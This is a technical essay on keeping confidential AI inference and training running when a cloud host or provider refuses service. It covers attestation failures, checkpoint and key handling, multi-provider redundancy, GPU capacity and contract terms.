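A gateway can avoid that wait by letting the client show text as it arrives and delay only irreversible actions. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, the gateway ends each answer with a signed record of its length and fingerprint. The client calculates both from the text it received and takes those actions only if they match the record. If a model fails after sending some text, the gateway doesn't let a second model continue, so a client never gets an answer combined from two models. A restarted gateway has new keys and can't resume the old session, so the client has to ask again.

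Repeating a request can be risky if the model can take actions. It may have ordered a drug before the host blocked the confirmation, and a second request could order it twice. The host might also resend a recorded request, since Pauly and Thomson note that the underlying protocol gives no strong protection against replay. The hospital can avoid a double order by giving each order an identifier that the pharmacy's system accepts only once.

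Batches of results need the same care. Suppose the hospital submits 1,000 notes to be checked for a side effect, and the host stops the guest after 600, of which 12 mention it. The rate among the checked notes is 2%, but software that counts the 400 unchecked notes as negative will report 1.2%. The guest should attach each note's number to its result and finish with a signed total, so the client can recognise 600 results as a partial batch.

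A complete answer can still be false. *AEX* (2026), which describes a scheme for signing the link between a request and its output, includes shortened streams among the attacks it considers but explicitly doesn't try to prove that the model's answer is correct.

### A fine-tuning job ended overnight

Suppose the company's job runs on eight GPUs and saves a checkpoint every hour. If the host stops the job 55 minutes after the last checkpoint, the company loses about 7.3 GPU-hours of work. If a fault stopped the job at a random moment, the company would lose about half that on average.

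A malicious host can do much worse, because it can see when the guest writes to disk. It can wait until the job starts to save a checkpoint, stop the guest before the write finishes, and repeat this after every restart. Each run then lasts almost an hour but makes no lasting progress. Saving more often doesn't help, and neither does saving to another company's storage, because the host carries that traffic too.

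The job must also recognise a half-written checkpoint. It can write the whole file first, then a small authenticated record containing the file's fingerprint. After a restart, it can ignore any file without a matching record. The rollback defences described earlier protect the job from a complete but outdated checkpoint.

Whether anyone can still read the checkpoint depends on access to its key, and ANSSI describes two ways to control that access. The hardware can tie the key to one machine, and then the host can make the checkpoint unreadable by withholding that machine. Alternatively, a trusted outside party can release the key to any machine that passes attestation. ANSSI expects this second method to be more common in the cloud because workloads move between machines.

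A third possibility, which is easy to create by accident, is that even the company can't open its own checkpoint. This happens if the guest generates the key and keeps it only in memory, because the shutdown then destroys it. Destroying keys protects a prompt, but here it would make a night's training unrecoverable. The company should store a copy of the key outside the provider before the job starts.

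### Encrypted weights on the provider's disks

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a model owner can run a model on untrusted machines. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in a key service. After checking the guest's attestation report, the service decrypts the data key, re-encrypts it with a new public key from that report, and returns it.

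Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. Each leaves the owner in a different position when the host refuses to cooperate.

| Location of the key service | Main weakness | If the host refuses to run anything |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own key service | Someone who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the rules and decrypt the weights | The provider can withhold both the weights and the key |
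| A machine the owner controls | The owner must build and secure it, including the attestation checks | The owner still has the key, and needs another copy of the weights |
| Inside the TEE | It is hard to build, and may have only memory to store the key in | Ending the guest may destroy the key |

The last option protects best against theft, since the key never leaves the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the research organisation RAND effectively requires it for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. They also discuss destroying the unencrypted weights of such models once the encrypted version is ready.

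If the only copy of the weights is on the provider's disks and the only key is in the memory of a guest, the host could permanently destroy the model by ending the guest, which it can do at any time, even though it couldn't steal the model. I think the owner needs a second protected copy of the key before deleting anything, even though every extra copy is another target for thieves.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a guest has to load the weights. This gives an intruder fewer chances to request a key, but after every forced restart the model stays down until the service is back online. If the host keeps restarting the guest, the owner must either expose the service more often or leave the model down.

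After leaving the provider, the owner can't confirm that the provider has deleted the encrypted file. The file stays secret as long as the key does, so the owner has to protect the key for as long as the model is worth stealing.

### Four conditions and how to test them

These assurances rest on conditions that a customer can test before anything goes wrong.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The customer or an independent party checks attestation | Change one file that the measurement should cover and start the workload. The key service should refuse it |
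| The customer controls key release and has a copy of the keys outside the provider | Block the provider account, then decrypt a copy of a checkpoint elsewhere |
| The firmware is current | Compare the version in the report with the chip maker's newest list |
| Stored state is fresh | Put yesterday's disk back on a test machine. The workload should notice |

The first condition is the hardest to meet in full, because the measurements may not cover everything. In October 2025, ANSSI found no cloud offering that let customers check the whole start-up process of a confidential virtual machine. Providers often supply the first firmware without letting anyone review it, and some run the virtual TPM outside the guest.

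ANSSI concludes that confidential computing isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects better against an intruder with limited time than against a provider determined to read one customer's data.

It also matters who runs the verifier. On Microsoft's Azure, a Microsoft service checks the guest's report, and a Microsoft key vault then releases the disk key. This is convenient but doesn't help a customer who distrusts Microsoft. ANSSI points out that bringing one's own key doesn't solve this, because the customer still has to trust the provider to use it properly. Google's Confidential Space can use Intel's independent verifier instead. NCC Group's *Public Report*, a security review from spring 2025, covers this arrangement.

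With default settings, a verifier's firmware check can accept a machine as up to date when it lacks a fix that is 11 months old. According to Scott_R_Intel in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, Intel offers its verification data in an "early" and a "standard" version. The standard version is the default and follows 12 months later. Intel also publishes the number of its newest list, which a customer can compare with the number of the list their verifier used.

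### When the checks stop a working system

A system that requires attestation to run also stops when attestation breaks down. Phala's *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes such a case at the company, which rents out confidential virtual machines. On Intel machines, the service that signs attestation reports has to run on the same host as the guests. This service failed on one of Phala's hosts at 23:43, so none of the guests there could get a report and no new guest could start.

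Phala had no alarm for this and learned of it from a customer 71 minutes later. The engineers restarted the service, and the incident ended after 201 minutes. Nobody had attacked the service, but a malicious host could stop it on purpose, and customers would see the same errors.

Other outages have hit services that confidential workloads may depend on. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), customers in two US regions had trouble for almost six hours on 3 February getting the tokens that programs use to identify themselves to other Azure services. Microsoft doesn't mention confidential machines, but a workload that needed such a token to fetch its key would have been stuck. After a power failure in one region, *Azure status history* listed confidential virtual machines among those that might not start, because of a problem with storage rather than attestation.

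Attesting a GPU makes the customer depend on another company. Intel's verification service checks the processor's evidence and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If each company's service and the customer's key service are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently, at least one is down for about 26 hours a year, compared with about nine for a single service. NVIDIA offers its free attestation services for research and development "AS-IS", without enterprise support (NVIDIA, 2025), so they are a poor choice for a hospital.

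An outage of the outside services does less harm to a workload that is already running. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a model that already has its keys can keep answering. But if the host stops the guest during an outage, the guest can't restart until those services recover, so an attacker who knows about the outage can use it to prolong an otherwise brief interruption.

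Changes in the rules can also stop a machine that worked the day before:

- **Revoked certificates.** If a GPU's certificate has been revoked, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. A cloud customer has to wait for the provider to do that.
- **Unknown versions.** Attestation fails if NVIDIA has no reference record for the installed driver or GPU firmware, so even an update can cause an outage.
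- **Old processors.** Once Intel stops servicing a processor, a verifier that uses the newest data gets no positive result for it.
- **New registration.** After some firmware updates, the provider has to register the machine with Intel again, according to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*. Only the host can do this.
- **Access rules.** NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an access key from 15 August 2025. A customer who missed the notice risked failed checks on an otherwise sound system.

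### Old approvals or no service

A verifier that can't reach these services has to rely on stored data or stop. Intel requires production systems to keep local copies of its verification data instead of requesting it each time, and these copies expire 30 days after download.

A verifier that relies on a stored revocation list can accept a key that has since been revoked. After the TEE.fail attack, the researchers ran a program that produced forged attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists in November 2025 and told customers to use copies dated after the afternoon of 9 November. The program came with a verification tool that contained an older list and kept accepting the forgeries. A verifier that downloaded its list on 8 November and kept it for the full 30 days could have accepted them until 8 December.

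Suppose a verifier refreshes its lists every r days and rejects any list more than m days old. It can keep working through any outage of the list service that lasts up to m − r days. A revoked key normally remains usable for up to r days, but an attacker who blocks the refresh can extend that to m days. With daily refreshes and a seven-day limit, the verifier can work for six days without the service, and an attacker can keep a revoked key usable for at most seven. With a 30-day limit, the figures are 29 and 30 days.

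The provider often runs the store of verification data. It can't alter Intel's signed lists, but it could keep supplying an old one until it expires. A customer worried about the provider should keep their own copies and set their own limit on how old a list can be, perhaps two days for patient records and longer for less sensitive work.

Stored lists wouldn't have helped Phala's customers, because the host couldn't produce new reports for anyone to check. New guests should wait, since it would be unsafe to reuse an approval given to a different guest with different keys. A guest that is still running has the keys the verifier approved, so it can reasonably continue through a short outage unless someone has found a serious flaw in the meantime.

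## How can a customer keep an AI service running if one host refuses?

If one host refuses to run an AI service, the customer can keep it running only if another host can take over, because everything inside the protected machine stops when the machine does. The second host must be able to start the workload, obtain its keys and handle its load without help from the first.

### Two regions or two providers

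Large cloud providers divide their data centres into regions so that a fire or power failure in one doesn't affect the others. If two services are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year, compared with almost nine hours for one. Switching between services also takes time. If the first service fails ten times a year and the customer's software needs five minutes to notice and switch, users lose 50 minutes of service a year.

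Being able to move a service to another cloud region protects it well against local damage. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026), customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud, had to move their workloads to other regions because of damage during the Iran war.

But when a provider refuses a customer, it does so in all its regions. Suppose a provider suspends a customer's account once in ten years, for eight hours. That averages 48 minutes of downtime a year, about 90 times the 32 seconds, and adding more regions doesn't reduce it.

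The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes an outage at UniSuper, a retirement fund with 615,000 members. The fund had copies in more than one region, but Google accidentally deleted them all, and the fund needed a backup held by another company to recover.

The second case involved Railway, a company that hosts software for about three million users on Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action by Google suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026. Workloads on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running, but Railway's network relied on a service in Google Cloud to find them. The network had stored recent routes, which began to expire after about 15 minutes. Eventually, users could not reach workloads on any of the three.

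Google restored access to the account within ten minutes. The disks, machines and network still had to recover separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

Railway's engineers write that the suspension was incorrect and that Google gave individual customers no notice. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports Google's claim that it had found a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension.

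A confidential workload could make such a mistake harder to clear up, since the provider can't look inside to see whether the guest is mining cryptocurrency. The customer could offer an attestation report that identifies the software, but the provider would have to be willing to check it.

### Refusal by decision

Providers also cut customers off deliberately. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Guardian had reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company's terms prohibit such use and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

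Memory encryption would probably not have changed the outcome. Smith writes that Microsoft did not access the ministry's content and relied on its own business records. The evidence included the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A provider has similar records for confidential virtual machines because it needs them to bill customers.

A model's developer can also withdraw it, even if every host is willing to run it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic disagreed with the order and believed it was a response to a narrow way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

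Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The model returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft to follow, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. A customer with accounts at all three clouds would therefore still have lost the model. A model from another developer, or one whose weights the customer holds, would have been more useful than a second cloud. The hospital in the earlier examples would need to test the substitute in advance, because it may summarise the same notes differently.

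Customers outside the provider's home country also need to know whose orders the provider must obey. Section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, France's security standard for cloud services, covers protection from non-European law. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet that section's requirements. This seems even clearer for availability than for secrecy, since encryption can't stop a provider from obeying an order to shut a customer down. ANSSI advises anyone who considers their provider potentially hostile to choose one they trust or to use dedicated hardware in a building they control.

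### What moving takes

Moving a confidential workload is harder than moving an ordinary one because the key service must recognise the new machine. For *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues rented a confidential machine with an H100 GPU and an AMD processor from Microsoft Azure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that Google Cloud's confidential H100 machine needs Intel TDX. A hospital that wants to use both clouds therefore needs attestation rules for AMD and Intel.

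A customer can't simply reuse the same list of approved fingerprints with a second host. AMD and Intel measure a starting guest differently, so the same disk image produces different fingerprints. Their certificates also trace back to different companies, and their firmware versions follow different numbering schemes. Providers often supply a guest's first firmware themselves, so fingerprints can differ even between two providers with the same processor.

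Each software update then needs new approved values for every platform. If the hospital forgets to update the standby's values, it may not find out until the first host refuses and the key service rejects the standby.

The hospital needs to have several things ready before a refusal:

- **The weights.** The second provider must already have an encrypted copy, since the first may refuse to send one.
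- **The keys.** Both hosts must be able to reach the key service, and neither provider should run it. Otherwise the key service could fail the hospital in the same way that the routing service failed Railway.
- **The way in.** The hospital's software must know the second host's address and accept its attestation. An outage is a bad time to update every client.
- **Everything else the workload uses.** ANSSI notes that cloud customers very rarely rely only on virtual machines they control. They also use the provider's databases, identity checks and monitoring, which all need a replacement elsewhere.

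The best test is to block the first provider's account for an hour and start the whole service from nothing at the second provider. Testing only a running standby could miss a dependency that the service needs at start-up.

Once the weights and keys are available, loading them can be quick. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang loaded a model with about 120 billion parameters onto a confidential Blackwell GPU. This took 287 seconds with the default software and 8.4 seconds with a loader that used several protected channels at once.

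Two providers are enough for a service that stores nothing between requests, but not for one that depends on a protected count, such as the research service with its limit of ten questions. A majority of the machines that store the count must agree. If two providers host those machines, one of them has at least half, and the rest can't form a majority without it. With three providers, the customer could split five machines two, two and one, so that at least three remain if any one provider refuses. Railway plans something similar, spreading its databases over Google Cloud, AWS and its own machines so that a majority survives the loss of any one.

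Apple runs Private Cloud Compute both in its own data centres and on Google's machines, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Apple hasn't disclosed its capacity commitments, so outsiders can't tell whether its own data centres could carry the full load if Google's machines stopped.

### How much spare capacity to buy

The second host needs enough GPUs to carry the load in confidential mode, and test results vary on how much this mode reduces capacity. Among four recent studies, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports both the smallest and the largest losses, depending on the software.

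| Test | GPU and processor | Lost throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, 2025 | H100 with AMD | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | H100 with Intel TDX | 15.0% and 17.5% for two models at a fixed request rate |
| Yin and Wang, 2026 | Blackwell B300 with Intel TDX | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid, 2026 | Blackwell B200 with Intel TDX | 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

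Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. Most of the slowdown comes from moving instructions and data between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test with about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode when the processor sent the instructions separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them as one bundle.

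Faster GPUs can increase the relative loss, because the protected channel doesn't speed up with them. Yin and Wang found that the same serving software lost about 10% on a smaller Blackwell GPU and about 26% on the B300. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the loss in one of their tests.

These two teams work for confidential computing companies, Confidential.ai and Phala, so their results show what specialists can achieve. Yin and Wang's main figures also come from single runs. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla tested a rented Google Cloud machine, which may be closer to what a hospital would get without specialist tuning. They recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point.

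Redundancy multiplies the extra GPUs that confidential mode requires. Suppose a service needs 100 GPUs in ordinary mode. If confidential mode reduces throughput by 15%, the service needs 100/0.85, or about 118. Two providers that can each carry the whole load need 236 between them. The total would be 208 with a 3% loss and 308 with a 35% loss, so tuning the software to cut the loss from 35% to 3% could save 100 GPUs.

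A third provider also reduces the total. If any two of the three can carry the load, each needs 59 GPUs, for a total of 177. In general, if the load needs L GPUs and the customer divides them equally among N providers, surviving the loss of one takes

L × N/(N − 1)

GPUs, rounded up. But every additional provider needs its own attestation rules and another copy of the weights.

If the standby host has too little spare capacity, a refusal by the first host can lead to very long waits. Wang and colleagues kept 32 requests in progress on one GPU running the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median wait for the first piece of an answer was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. The confidential machine had already reached its limit at that load, so the comparison doesn't represent normal operation, but a standby that suddenly receives twice its usual traffic may also reach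 its limit.

A customer could save money by renting backup GPUs from a second provider only after the first refuses service. This may work if the first provider has suspended only that customer. If the first provider's whole cloud is down, many of its customers will be looking for GPUs at the same time, and the second provider may have none left.

Small models can also run without a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 inside TDX and SGX on Intel CPUs and lost less than 10% of throughput. The 7-billion-parameter version produced words faster than people usually read, but the 70-billion version was too slow when it had to use two CPUs. A hospital could keep a small model on confidential CPUs for urgent notes and let the other notes wait.

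### How often a training job should save its work

A training job can move to another provider only from its last complete checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more frequently reduces the work that could be lost but takes time away from training. Young's 1974 formula gives a checkpoint interval that balances the two.

Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints and M the mean time between failures. Saving uses about C/T of the time. A random failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and wastes T/2 of work, so failures cost about T/(2M) of the time. The total,

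C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

T = √(2CM).

If saving takes 5 minutes and failures come every 24 hours (1,440 minutes) on average, T = √(2 × 5 × 1,440) = 120 minutes. A job that saves every two hours loses about 8.3% of its time. The exact interval doesn't matter much, since the job would lose about 10.4% if it saved every hour or every four hours.

The formula assumes that failures occur at random, regardless of what the job is doing. If random faults stopped the job every two hours on average, saving about every 35 minutes would limit the loss to roughly 29%. But no interval helps if a hostile host stops the job during every save.

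The customer can respond by limiting how many runs may fail in a row. With random failures every 24 hours on average, the chance that one interrupts a two-hour run or the five-minute save after it is

1 − e^(−125/1,440) ≈ 8.3%.

The probability of three such failures in a row is about 1 in 1,700. After three, the customer should move the job to another provider without waiting to find out whether the first host is malicious or has a faulty machine. On eight GPUs, this rule would waste at most 50 GPU-hours.

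The rule works only if the second provider already has the last good checkpoint. The job should therefore count a checkpoint as saved only after the second provider confirms that it has received the whole file.

### What a contract pays

Cloud contracts usually include a service-level agreement, in which the provider promises a percentage of uptime and refunds part of the bill if it falls short. Suppose the hospital pays $20,000 a month for GPU machines. The provider promises 99.9% uptime and refunds 10% of the bill below that level, or 30% below 99%. An eight-hour outage in a 30-day month lowers uptime to 98.9%, so the hospital gets $6,000 back.

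The customer's losses could be far larger than the refund. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an Uptime Institute survey in which 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000. The refund would cover 6% of a $100,000 loss. Haranas also cites New Relic's estimate that high-impact outages cost an average of $1.85 million an hour, but New Relic sells software for detecting such outages.

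The hospital may not get even the $6,000 if the host refused deliberately. Service-level agreements commonly exclude downtime caused by suspending an account under the contract or by events outside the provider's control, which might include a government order. They also tend to count a machine as available if it runs and has a network connection, so a confidential machine that can't obtain an attestation report might still qualify.

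A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for more useful terms, such as notice before a suspension, time to retrieve its data, and reserved capacity for restarting. Railway regained access to its account within minutes but took hours to restore its service, which suggests that notice helps more than a fast response afterwards. A notice period would not bind a provider that has to obey an immediate order, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

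### More keys and more machines to trust

A standby that is ready to run needs access to the keys. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing a given copy of a key in a year, keeping two independent copies raises the chance that at least one is stolen to about 2%.

Secret sharing avoids much of this drawback. The customer splits the key into three pieces held by different organisations, so that any two pieces can reconstruct it but one alone reveals nothing. Each holder checks the guest's attestation before releasing its piece. If a thief has the same 1% chance of getting each piece, the chance of getting two or more is about 0.03%. If each holder is available 99.9% of the time, fewer than two will be available for only about 95 seconds a year. These figures assume independent failures. If all three holders use the same verification software, one bug could release every piece.

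Both hosts still have to decrypt the weights to use them. If the customer accepts machines from either AMD or Intel, an attacker who breaks either vendor's protection can steal the model. For the most sensitive parts of Apple's Google Cloud deployment, attestation instead relies on at least two independent vendors. An attacker has to compromise more than one of them, but a failure at any required vendor could stop new machines from joining the service.

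A customer can reduce the exposure by having the key service withhold keys from the standby until two employees approve the switch. If approval took 20 minutes, the AI service would be down for 20 minutes after each refusal, but the weights would be on the second provider's machines only after an approved switch. The employees should also ask why the first host stopped, because an attacker who has broken into the second provider's machines might have caused the refusal to get the keys sent there.
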